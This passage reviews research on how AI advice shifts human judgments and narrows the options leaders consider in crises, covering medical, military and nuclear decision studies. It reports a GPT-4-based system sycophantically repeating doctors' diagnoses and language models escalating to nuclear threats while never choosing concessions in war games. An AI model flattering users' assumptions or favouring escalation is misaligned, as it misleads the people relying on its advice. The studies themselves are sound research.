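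In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts estimated again, this time with an AI's predictions on screen. The AI's prediction had nearly as much influence on the second estimate as the expert's own first one, and more when time was short. The predictions improved accuracy overall, but experts replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

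Some of this apparent influence may not have come from the AI. The experts examined each image afresh, so an expert whose second estimate was more accurate than the first would have moved toward a correct AI figure even without seeing it. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who had 25 seconds disagreed with an AI's mistakes more often than people who had 10. Rosbach and colleagues note that other researchers have found less reliance on automation in urgent situations. Leaders in a crisis usually have hours or days to decide, and none of these experiments reproduced that timescale.

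Other results limit how far the findings on pathologists generalize. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged with an AI's support how likely it was that someone was guilty, and only 25 of 150 accepted its incorrect assessment. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people talked with a language model or a human adviser before deciding on a donation. They preferred the model's advice, but their final decisions did not differ from those of people who had no advice. Donations depend partly on values, and advice may change those less than it changes an estimate of a tumor. Whether to risk a war also depends on values, so a leader might give a lot of weight to an AI's probability estimate and very little to its recommendation.

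### Two sources of advice, and advisers who adjust

Leaders usually hear from more than one source. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a city manager making forecasts. In some rounds, they saw recommendations from both an organization's AI and a personal AI assistant. They gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgment and about two-thirds to the two systems combined. If both systems ran on the same model, a leader who behaved this way would be counting one opinion twice. Human advisers may have less combined influence. Yaniv (2012) reports that people who already hold an opinion give other people's opinions about the same total weight, almost regardless of how many there are.

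AI advice can also change what human advisers tell a leader. Liu and Sinchaisri model an adviser who can predict an AI's advice but not whether the leader will consult it. In a hypothetical case, the leader and the adviser both think there is a 30% chance of an attack, and the adviser wants the leader to keep that estimate. The AI will estimate 60%. The leader consults the AI half the time, trusts the adviser's estimate as much as their own initial one, and trusts the AI's twice as much.

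| What the adviser says | Leader's estimate without the AI | Leader's estimate with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the adviser's real view | 30% | 45% |
| 18%, the best choice in the model | 24% | 42% |

By understating the danger, the adviser keeps the leader's estimate closer to 30% on average, measured by squared error. But a leader who never opens the AI gets worse advice than before. In the forecasting game, where the personal AI's advice contained errors, a simpler version of this adjustment reduced the players' average error. In a real crisis, an adviser might exaggerate to offset an AI that was right.

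### Seeing the advice before or after forming a view

Leaders who see an AI assessment first have no estimate of their own to compare it with. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge classroom problems before seeing AI advice, after seeing it, or without it. For each problem, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one problem, a student seldom spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on students at random.

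When the advice was misleading, trainees who had judged first had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason, and about 0.4 times the odds of copying the bad advice completely. When the advice was good, the order made no clear difference, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate disadvantage to judging first. Such a disadvantage is plausible because people who already hold an opinion tend to give too little weight to other opinions.

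Doctors in another trial did at least as well when they saw the advice first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 built to work with doctors. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% with ordinary references. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

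The two results are compatible if early advice is more persuasive whether or not it is correct. Everett and colleagues' AI scored 87% on its own, so doctors gained by following it, while Yan had written half the recommendations in the other study to mislead. A leader facing a new kind of crisis cannot know beforehand whether the AI's advice will be reliable or misleading.

### From a shifted number to a lost option

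None of these shifts in itself removes an option, but they can change which one the leader chooses. Suppose the leader in the ship example thinks that letting a weapon through would be twice as bad as boarding an innocent ship. Boarding then makes sense if the chance of a weapon is above one in three. Advice that raises the leader's estimate from 20% to 40% changes the choice, even if the leader has weighed every alternative carefully. If the leader thought the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the same shift would not change the choice.

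Anchoring narrows the considered set only if the number seems decisive and the leader stops thinking about the alternatives. There is little evidence for this. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* reports an experiment that gave people access to advice at different stages of their work. Advice affected the hypotheses people generated less than it affected the judgments they then formed, which suggests that it mainly affects how people weigh ideas they already have. Gettys's experiment with the bakery and the dump suggests otherwise, since a single suggestion changed the kinds of explanation people listed.

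*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the closest measured link between AI advice and a neglected option. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a weak language model almost always got wrong.

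| Version of the experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared wrong answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| Advice on request, small payments for accuracy | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, small payments for accuracy | 39% | 7% |

In one of the experiments without payments, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10% when AI advice was available, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. The payments made people ask for advice less often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

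In a crisis, the closest equivalent to declining to answer is to say that the evidence is too weak to act on and wait for more. The experiments suggest that people make this choice much less often when they are given a ready answer. They don't establish that people failed to consider it, because participants could always decline, and some may have thought about doing so but decided that the AI was probably right. Participants answering film trivia also had little knowledge with which to challenge a wrong answer, whereas advisers in a crisis usually have some.

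Advice against an option can have a more direct effect. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), people moved away from good treatments that an AI had wrongly advised against.

### Equivalent descriptions and selective emphasis

Framing covers two things that are easy to confuse. Someone can describe the same facts in different words, or choose which facts to stress.

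In a well-known set of framing experiments, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two plans for rescuing 600 people in danger. One plan would certainly save 200, and the other was a gamble on saving everyone. Most people preferred the certain plan when the options were described in terms of lives saved. Most preferred the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, with the certain plan leaving 400 dead. If both descriptions mean the same thing, a consistent person should make the same choice each time, but some readers may not see them as equivalent, since "will save 200" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated.

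General Sweeney's 1962 forecast can illustrate the difference between wording and emphasis. Telling Kennedy that a strike would destroy 90 percent of about 30 known missiles differs only in wording from telling him that about three of them would survive. Telling him that about 20 missiles would remain in Cuba changes the emphasis, because that figure includes missiles nobody had found.

Selective emphasis is harder to criticize than inconsistent wording because every briefing has to leave something out. It can also widen the range of options leaders consider, as when McNamara recast the missiles in Cuba as a domestic political problem.

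### Manipulation in decision-making groups

In *Framing the National Interest*, the political scientist Zeev Maoz (1990) argues that someone who controls the framing can change a group's choice without changing what its members want. Psychologists had long known that people often choose differently in a group than they would alone, and mostly explained this by changes in the members' preferences. Maoz argues that the cause may instead be someone manipulating the process, and draws examples from American and Israeli crises.

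One case is President Truman's decision to defend South Korea in June 1950. Truman later recalled that nobody had suggested backing away, because the invasion tested five years of talk about collective security. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, testified that the advisers pointed out difficulties with sending American forces, but that none of them opposed doing so when they had the chance. With the choice framed as a test of collective security, staying out meant abandoning a principle, and it hardly counted as an option.

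The case is better evidence of agreement than of manipulation. Truman and his advisers described the meetings afterwards, when they had reason to stress their unity. They may also have shared the belief in collective security before the meetings began.

Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982 is a clearer example. In December 1981 most of the cabinet rejected a plan for a large invasion, called Big Pines. Ariel Sharon, the defense minister, and Menachem Begin, the prime minister, tried at least five more times by May 10 to win support for some kind of invasion. On the last attempt, a majority supported a limited plan, but seven of the 18 ministers voted against it, and the cabinet shelved it again. Once the invasion began in June, Sharon authorized advances that the cabinet had not approved and would almost certainly have refused. Each advance pushed ministers to approve further steps against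 their better judgment.

An AI aid could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If officers ask only for the best next step from the current position, the software may give a sensible answer each time. A leader could approve ten such steps without comparing the final position with the original alternatives.

Maoz recognizes that framing experiments differ from foreign policy, because experimenters give accurate information to participants who all know about the same amount about the problem. He argues that framing may work even better on real decision-makers, since it changes choices in the laboratory even when nothing prevents a rational decision. But real groups also include people who offer rival descriptions of the problem. Maoz points out that Henry Kissinger could frame problems easily because nearly all of President Nixon's information on foreign policy went through him,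 and that less centralized systems leave more room for competing accounts. Software that summarizes every report for every office would put its designers in something like Kissinger's position.

### How "attack imminent" removes options

An assessment can make options look unavailable without mentioning them. For example, "attack imminent" describes what an enemy will do, but it also implies a deadline. If the attack will come within the hour, a leader cannot wait for tomorrow's satellite pictures or send an envoy. Those options then seem ruled out, though nobody has argued against them.

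The same evidence often supports a less restrictive description. Suppose missile crews have left their barracks, as they did during each of the last four annual exercises. An aid that labels the movement "attack preparation, high confidence" leaves the leader to decide how to respond to an attack. If it instead reports the movement and the past exercises together, the leader is more likely to think of calling the other capital or looking again in the morning. Descriptions of intention have a similar effect, because talks seem pointless with an enemy who has decided to attack but promising with one who is afraid of being attacked.

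When an attack really is imminent, leaders are justified in dropping the slow options. But the phrase "imminent attack" combines a probability, a time limit and a claim about intention, and an error in any of them can lead leaders to drop options they still have. In a policy brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a collection written for the Australian government, Benjamin Zala says he wants governments to assess the risks of AI in early-warning intelligence as well as in launch orders, and to limit what they use AI-assisted warnings for.

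### When the AI echoes the question

A leader's question can also frame the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyze each case independently before it considered the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample they later checked, the system's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, and in 3% when it had received only the case. The system was supposed to offer five diagnoses to broaden doctors' thinking, but a list that repeats the doctor's three has room for only two new ones.

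This exploratory analysis covered 58 cases and used a model that is now old. Doctors in that group also improved on their unaided scores, so the echo did not make the advice useless. Everett and colleagues connect the echo to sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with users, which they attribute partly to training that rewards answers people like. The donation study draws a related conclusion, that the model's advice depends on the user as well as on the model.

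An AI answer that merely repeats a leader's assumption is especially misleading when the leader takes it for a second opinion. Suppose a leader is 60% sure that an attack is coming and consults an independent analyst who is right 80% of the time, whether or not an attack is coming. If the analyst agrees, the leader should become about 86% sure. If an AI agrees only because the leader's question assumed an attack, the leader should stay at 60%. According to research reviewed in *What's the Difference?*, AI advice that matches a person's first view can raise their confidence even while other explanations remain plausible.

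Everett and colleagues' results therefore show that forming a view first gives leaders some protection from bad advice, but telling the AI that view may make its answer less independent. Leaders could avoid this by writing their view down and leaving it out of what they ask the AI.

### Machine-made scenarios and detached analysis

These effects could do the most harm in nuclear crises. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) describes human bias as a critical and neglected factor in such crises. Researchers disagree about whether AI would worsen this bias.

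The pessimistic argument concerns "synthetic foresight," scenarios of the future that generative AI produces and leaders treat as forecasts. Planners have always imagined possible wars to prepare for surprises, but AI can add exact probabilities, vivid animations and constant updates. On this view, repetition makes unlikely catastrophes seem normal, and a confident label makes an ambiguous move look hostile. Each side's software then classifies the other's precautions as preparations for war, and bargaining or restraint comes to seem unrealistic.

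An invented crisis over Taiwan illustrates the argument. An American AI system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. One officer says the Chinese movements could be a drill, and another mentions that diplomatic channels are still open. The admiral disperses aircraft anyway. Chinese software then estimates a 91% chance of an American attack, China readies its missiles, and the American estimate rises to 95%. Officers raised both alternatives, so even this scenario shows leaders giving options too little weight more than it shows them overlooking options.

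Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, scholars of international relations, make the optimistic case in another of the briefs that Erskine collected. They want leaders to have "security dilemma sensibility", an openness to the possibility that an opponent is acting out of fear and that their own actions helped cause it. A leader who sees fear as well as aggression may consider reassurance or a trade, not just ways to resist. Wheeler and Holmes argue that AI could help by finding patterns that analysts overlook. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarizes their view that AI's unemotional perspective can help decipher an opponent's various motives, but that humans must make the decision. They also warn that relying too much on AI could weaken the personal contact that trust depends on.

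Wheeler and Holmes rely on theory and on thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed some Soviet officials. Both sides therefore argue from imagined uses of AI and have not measured how leaders use it. Their premises can still be compared with evidence from elsewhere.

The pessimistic argument assumes that leaders will give machine-made forecasts too much authority. The advice experiments support this only in part, since people usually move less than halfway toward advice, and most of those judging guilt rejected the AI's error. The film experiments fit the argument better, because people in them almost entirely stopped admitting ignorance. The argument also assumes that vividness matters, but none of the advice experiments tested animated scenarios. Gettys's study of stories about a car dealership gives this second assumption some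 indirect support, since people who had explained one ending kept returning to the same explanation.

The argument also assumes that AI speeds up decisions, but players in a 2024 war game about Taiwan delayed theirs to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Simulations in which a language model decides whether to launch are even weaker evidence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate that decision, but that AI may already be making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, including by miscalculation.

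Wheeler and Holmes assume that AI analysis is detached. A language model does not share a president's fear of losing a city, but Everett and colleagues' system repeated what its users already believed. A frightened leader who asks how to stop an attack may get a calm, well-organized answer that accepts that an attack is coming. The model's detachment would be more useful if someone asked why the other side might be afraid.

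The optimistic argument also depends on leaders listening to the AI. On the first evening of the missile crisis, Bundy had to remind Kennedy of the American missiles in Turkey. An AI could have reminded him too, and perhaps inferred that Khrushchev also felt threatened. But its account of Soviet fears might have influenced Kennedy as much as Thompson's support for the blockade did, or as little as the paper on the blockade that he already had.

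An experiment could test both arguments. Groups of officials would work on the same crisis, some with an animated scenario of escalation and others with an analysis of the opponent's fears. An AI would produce half of the scenarios and half of the analyses, and human analysts would produce the rest. Researchers would record whether the groups kept discussing talks and delay. If groups given the animated scenario stopped discussing them no matter who had made it, the vividness would be the problem, and human planners could cause it too.

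## The range of options that AI systems propose

An AI aid can describe every option on its list neutrally and still leave out the best one. Critics of these aids assume that they omit options a human staff would have included, but few researchers have compared the two kinds of list. The US Air Force has compared software with human planners on tactical problems, and one university gave the same international crisis to a language model and a team of mostly former officials. Most other tests have models choose from a fixed list. Their choices show which kinds of options they favor, but not which ones they would omit from a list of their own.

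### The Air Force trials of 2025

In 2025 the Air Force ran DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of short experiments in Las Vegas. Six industry teams and one military team built planning software and tested it against the work of military crews.

The 30-fold increase in solutions over human-only teams came from the second trial, DASH 2, that summer. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, about as accurately as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

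The task was to find the best available weapon for destroying an already identified target, so all 300 solutions were ways to destroy the same thing. Having that many can help a commander, for instance when an aircraft breaks down or several attacks have to happen at once. But the trial could not have shown greater variety, because the task allowed only one kind of answer.

DASH 3, held that September, gave crews from the United States, Canada and Britain broader problems. They had to plan an air strike, move aircraft away from a damaged base, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a Navy ship that had lost power. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account from January 2026, that 97% of the best system's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. Only 48% of the plans people made met that standard, and people typically took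 about 19 minutes, while the software needed less than one. Richards and Arrington explain that a viable plan is one that could work within limits such as fuel and the available mix of forces.

The comparison is between the best AI tool and typical human crews. Henley gives no score for the other tools or for the best crew. Even if the tools and crews were equally good on average, the best of six or seven tools would be expected to score about 1.3 standard deviations above that average by luck. Luck probably explains some of the 49-point gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, because that would require scores to have a standard deviation of nearly 40 points.

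Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers had deliberately put the crews under stress and outside their usual training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, but the people forgot or misremembered much of it under pressure. The company behind the 97% score had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

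A real crisis also puts people under stress and in unfamiliar situations, but its data will not be prepared in advance, because nobody will have cleaned up the first reports of an unexpected event. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action was one of 13 steps toward a plan that units could carry out.

A set of viable plans can also lack variety. Ohlund's example of a rich set of options was a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refueling and other support. Those routes are real alternatives for a mission planner, but not for a president deciding whether to bomb at all. Viability still affects coverage, because a plan that cannot work adds nothing to a list. If half of a staff's plans fail because of fuel or timing, the leader may lose a whole kind of response that better planning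 software would have kept available.

The Air Force continued the series in 2026. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) presents a larger experiment as a way to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Henley describes the sprint reported that September similarly. Speed is a sensible goal for a battle crew, but faster attacks do not give leaders more kinds of response to consider.

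### GPT-4 and a human team in the same crisis

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes an exercise that George Mason University ran in December 2023, with a task open enough to reveal differences in the variety of options proposed. Nine people played the deputy heads of American departments and agencies in a crisis over Taiwan. OpenAI's GPT-4, with no special training, played a second committee with the same nine roles. Each committee received the same background and advised the president over three turns, while staff members playing China responded to each separately.

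The crisis began when an American destroyer lost power near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese vessels surrounded it. China then moved to block trade routes, and Taiwan came under cyberattack. In the last turn, someone disabled an American satellite and Chinese troops gathered opposite two small islands that Taiwan controls.

| Kind of response | Human team | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Reach the destroyer, by force if necessary; escort merchant ships through the strait | Use force only if China directly threatens Americans; later, prepare a rapid response near the islands |
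| Cyber | Attack the systems jamming communications | Strengthen Taiwan's defenses and counter the jamming |
| Economic | Sanction whole sectors; cut a major Chinese bank off from international payments | Sanction some commanders; restrict trade slightly; find other markets for electronics |
| Diplomatic | Set red lines and threaten consequences | Hold high-level talks; condemn China in international bodies; explore legal action |
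| Humanitarian | None | Plan for evacuation and aid |
| Public communication | Statements about international law | A sustained campaign at home and abroad, with answers to Chinese propaganda |

GPT-4 covered more kinds of response than the human team, which concentrated on what it saw as the most pressing issues. In the debriefing, the human players said they would probably have considered the options they had missed, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. The players were judging options they themselves had missed, which is weaker evidence than a rating by outside experts, but it is a direct sign that an AI list can improve coverage.

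In most of the kinds of options that both GPT-4 and the human team proposed, GPT-4 left out the more forceful ones. It never proposed that the Navy keep the strait open to shipping. The human team thought of naval escorts because its members remembered the 1980s, when American warships protected tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War.

The organizers' questionnaires show that GPT-4 made two kinds of omission. The group questionnaire listed 21 possible responses, from diplomacy to a strategic nuclear strike. Cyberattacks on Chinese forces were on the list, so GPT-4 probably left them out of its advice because it leaned toward caution. Escorts were not listed, so the human team had to add them from memory, and GPT-4 apparently never came up with them. If the leader asked for every option, including risky ones, GPT-4 would include the cyberattacks but might still omit the escorts.

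The two lists are not quite equivalent, because the human list records what a committee decided after about half an hour of discussion, and committees drop ideas as they talk. GPT-4's list is closer to a first draft. Many of its items were also vague. No one could carry out "increase diplomatic pressure," for example, without knowing who should say what to whom. A leader would need to turn such items into specific courses of action before comparing them with the human team's plan for a particular bank.

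GPT-4 was unreliable in other ways. In the first turn, it ranked the goals of only four of its nine deputies. It still ranked the safety of American service members first even after the destroyer was under way again, while the human team shifted its priorities to keeping the strait open and ending the crisis peacefully.

China backed down against the human team but seized the two islands in the game against GPT-4. Jaffer and Jones attribute this difference largely to the human team's greater willingness to use force. However, the China team's players were Americans, and they overheard some of the human team's discussions. Each committee also played only one game, so the outcome is poor evidence about whose options were better.

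GPT-4 is now several generations old. Claude's memo on Iran for Alex de Waal is a more recent example of a model going beyond the question, but there was no human memo to compare it with. The larger and newer tests of models in crises have mostly had them choose from a fixed list of options.

### Which options models pick from a menu

Menu tests can show which options an aid is likely to rank first or recommend. One of the largest is the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by CSIS, a Washington research center, and Scale AI, one of the builders of Thunderforge. Its scenarios cover escalation, military intervention, cooperation and alliances, and many offer only two or three responses. The researchers tested the commercial models in December 2024.

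*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for seven models, 400 scenarios and 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two headquarters with the same reports could therefore receive different recommendations if they used different models. The models were most aggressive when advising the United States.

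In August 2026, CSIS and Scale AI published a follow-up on nuclear policy, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each model every prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

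Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. The models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea (31%) and least often for the United States (10%), whereas the earlier study found them most aggressive for the United States. However, the two studies asked about different actions, and some of the difference between countries may reflect their actual policies. In a quarter of the sampled answers for China, models mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

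The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same recommendation on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aid that shows only one recommendation may therefore hide alternatives that the same model would have recommended in another run, so the option a leader sees depends partly on chance.

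Jensen and colleagues also ran a small check that comes closer to testing for omissions. They added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts and let the models propose something else. The models made their own proposals in 40 of 136 answers. For 28 of the 40, at least one of two expert reviewers matched the proposal to the option the model had usually picked before. Most proposals combined listed options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In the arms control scenarios, where the only choices were to cooperate or not, all 14 proposals were forms of conditional cooperation.

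The models seldom produced a new kind of response, but their output did include objections to choices that were too crude. Such objections could be valuable in a crisis. Kennedy's final plan in 1962 also combined and modified options he already had, and a reviewer might have coded it as "blockade".

### The concessions that models never made

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a larger gap. Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

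Eight of the 30 options were conciliatory, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns of play. These options were symbolic gestures of restraint, a ceasefire proposal, surrender, and five withdrawals of increasing size, from reducing patrols to abandoning all forward positions. The most accommodating action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7% of decisions. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

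Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who proposed a ceasefire would lose territory unless the opponent was at least as restrained. The instructions also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, they stated that others would interpret backing down as weakness, and in another that success required "decisive nuclear action".

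The rules only partly explain the models' behavior, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns. Across all its games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak on Payne's scale was 175, the level of moving nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median peak was 900, between threatening to destroy cities and making final preparations to do so. The deadline result is more worrying for AI decision aids, because leaders in a crisis often believe they have a deadline.

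All eight conciliatory actions were available to the models throughout, so the games do not show that an AI would leave a ceasefire off a list. They suggest that an AI told to win might rank it last. The menu also did not include a trade of concessions like the one that helped end the missile crisis. Payne had no human players for comparison, and people might also have avoided concessions in a game that penalized them. A version that rewarded both sides for avoiding war would help separate the models' tendencies from the effect of the rules.

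The language of the game may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every simulation in English. Jensen and colleagues report that the same paper found some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

Whether models lean toward caution or escalation therefore depends heavily on the set-up. GPT-4 was more cautious than the people in the Taiwan exercise, where it advised a committee and had no score to maximize. The models in Payne's games commanded a country and could win. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models and a group of business students identical briefings and options. Comparisons like this can separate some of these influences.

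### Many answers and few ideas

Ecologists use a measure called the effective number to describe variety when one species dominates a forest. It can also show when a long AI-written list contains only a few ideas. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of a list that belong to each kind of option, then:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

An effective number of 3 means that the list is as varied as one with three equally common kinds of option. The example below shows the effective number for ten ways of dealing with the suspect Chinese ship.

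| The ten options | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|
| Ten boarding plans | 1.0 |
| Nine boarding plans and one inspection request | 1.4 |
| Five boarding plans and five inspection requests | 2.0 |
| Two plans of each of five kinds | 5.0 |

The effective number does not measure coverage. For example, in a list of nine boarding plans and one inspection request, the inspection request may be the best option, though a busy leader could overlook it.

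*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. It reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, and took this as a sign that different models were converging on the same ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) checked that claim with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and with 2,150 answers from the original project. A language model sorted the answers by what each compared time to.

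Models compared time to a river in 90% of the original answers and 81% of the newer ones. They compared it to a weaver in only 3% and 14%, and dozens of other comparisons made up the rest. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics tested, so the original example exaggerates how alike models' answers usually are.

Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how the original paper measured similarity. The paper used a score that approaches 1 when two texts are nearly the same, and counted scores above 0.8 as convergence. Answers to unrelated questions typically scored about 0.11, which made 0.8 look very high. But two answers to the same question typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence was real.

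The range of ideas depended heavily on whether answers gave one metaphor or several. Most of the newer models' answers gave one, and among these the effective number of ideas was 1.9. The other 132 of the 750 answers offered several, and including them raised the number to 6.2. Of the 37 different metaphors, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several. An aid that lists options may therefore include ideas that the same model would almost never give as its only recommendation.

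Asking for originality helped less. When the researchers told models to avoid clichés or to write as a startling poet, the answers became more varied by the similarity score, and the most common idea made up a smaller share of them. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similarly, an officer who asks an aid for "creative" options might get plans that are worded very differently but all involve boarding the ship.

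Consulting several models doesn't guarantee variety either. Suppose each of five models has an 85% chance of recommending boarding, which is about the river metaphor's share of the newer models' single-metaphor answers. Even if the models answered independently, all five would recommend boarding 44% of the time. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation to the leader, although it may only reflect a shared tendency to give that answer.

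Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that models differ more than this in a crisis. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, 27 gave significantly different patterns of answers to the escalation scenarios. But models with different patterns can still agree much of the time. Even GLM, the Chinese model that chose nuclear options most often, recommended something else 77% of the time. And because the menu was fixed, the models could differ only in how often they chose each item and could not propose options of their own.

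Human staffs have favorite answers too, as Kennedy's advisers did on the first day of the missile crisis. To judge whether AI makes this worse, researchers would need human answers to the same questions, and these are becoming hard to collect. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might have chosen it just as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of the responses and did not use the responses as a baseline.

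## Experiments with officials and officers who use AI advice

An AI-written list can narrow a leader's options only by influencing the people who read it. Researchers have tested how cadets, officers and officials respond to AI, but they mostly recorded whether people accepted advice, trusted it or hesitated. No published experiment appears to have counted the options that officials weigh in a crisis with and without AI. The existing studies do show how readily people with military or policy backgrounds accept advice from software.

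### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

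People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When there are only two possible answers, advice of this kind contradicts a person about half the time, so people switched to the adviser's answer in at most about 46% of disagreements. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

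Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching also varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, 25% in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as beginners' overconfidence, in which people know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognize its limits.

But switching can be reasonable. In practice, the average participant identified 2.65 of the five aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice, and following an extensively tested adviser would be sensible. The participants at the peak therefore relied on AI the most, but they may not have relied on it too much.

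Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
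| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two rates for AI advice appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. So the cadets' greater skill at the task does not seem to explain the whole difference.

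The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Testing made almost no difference to how often the public group switched. This contrast is the main evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the adviser deserved.

Cadets rejected correct advice in 229 of 516 rounds, but this figure is harder to interpret. If the advice was correct in about half of the 516 rounds, as the design implies, they rejected correct advice almost 90% of the time. That rate is implausible for people who had correctly identified 77% of the aircraft in practice, unless the count includes cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. The result is therefore weak evidence that officers are too suspicious of AI.

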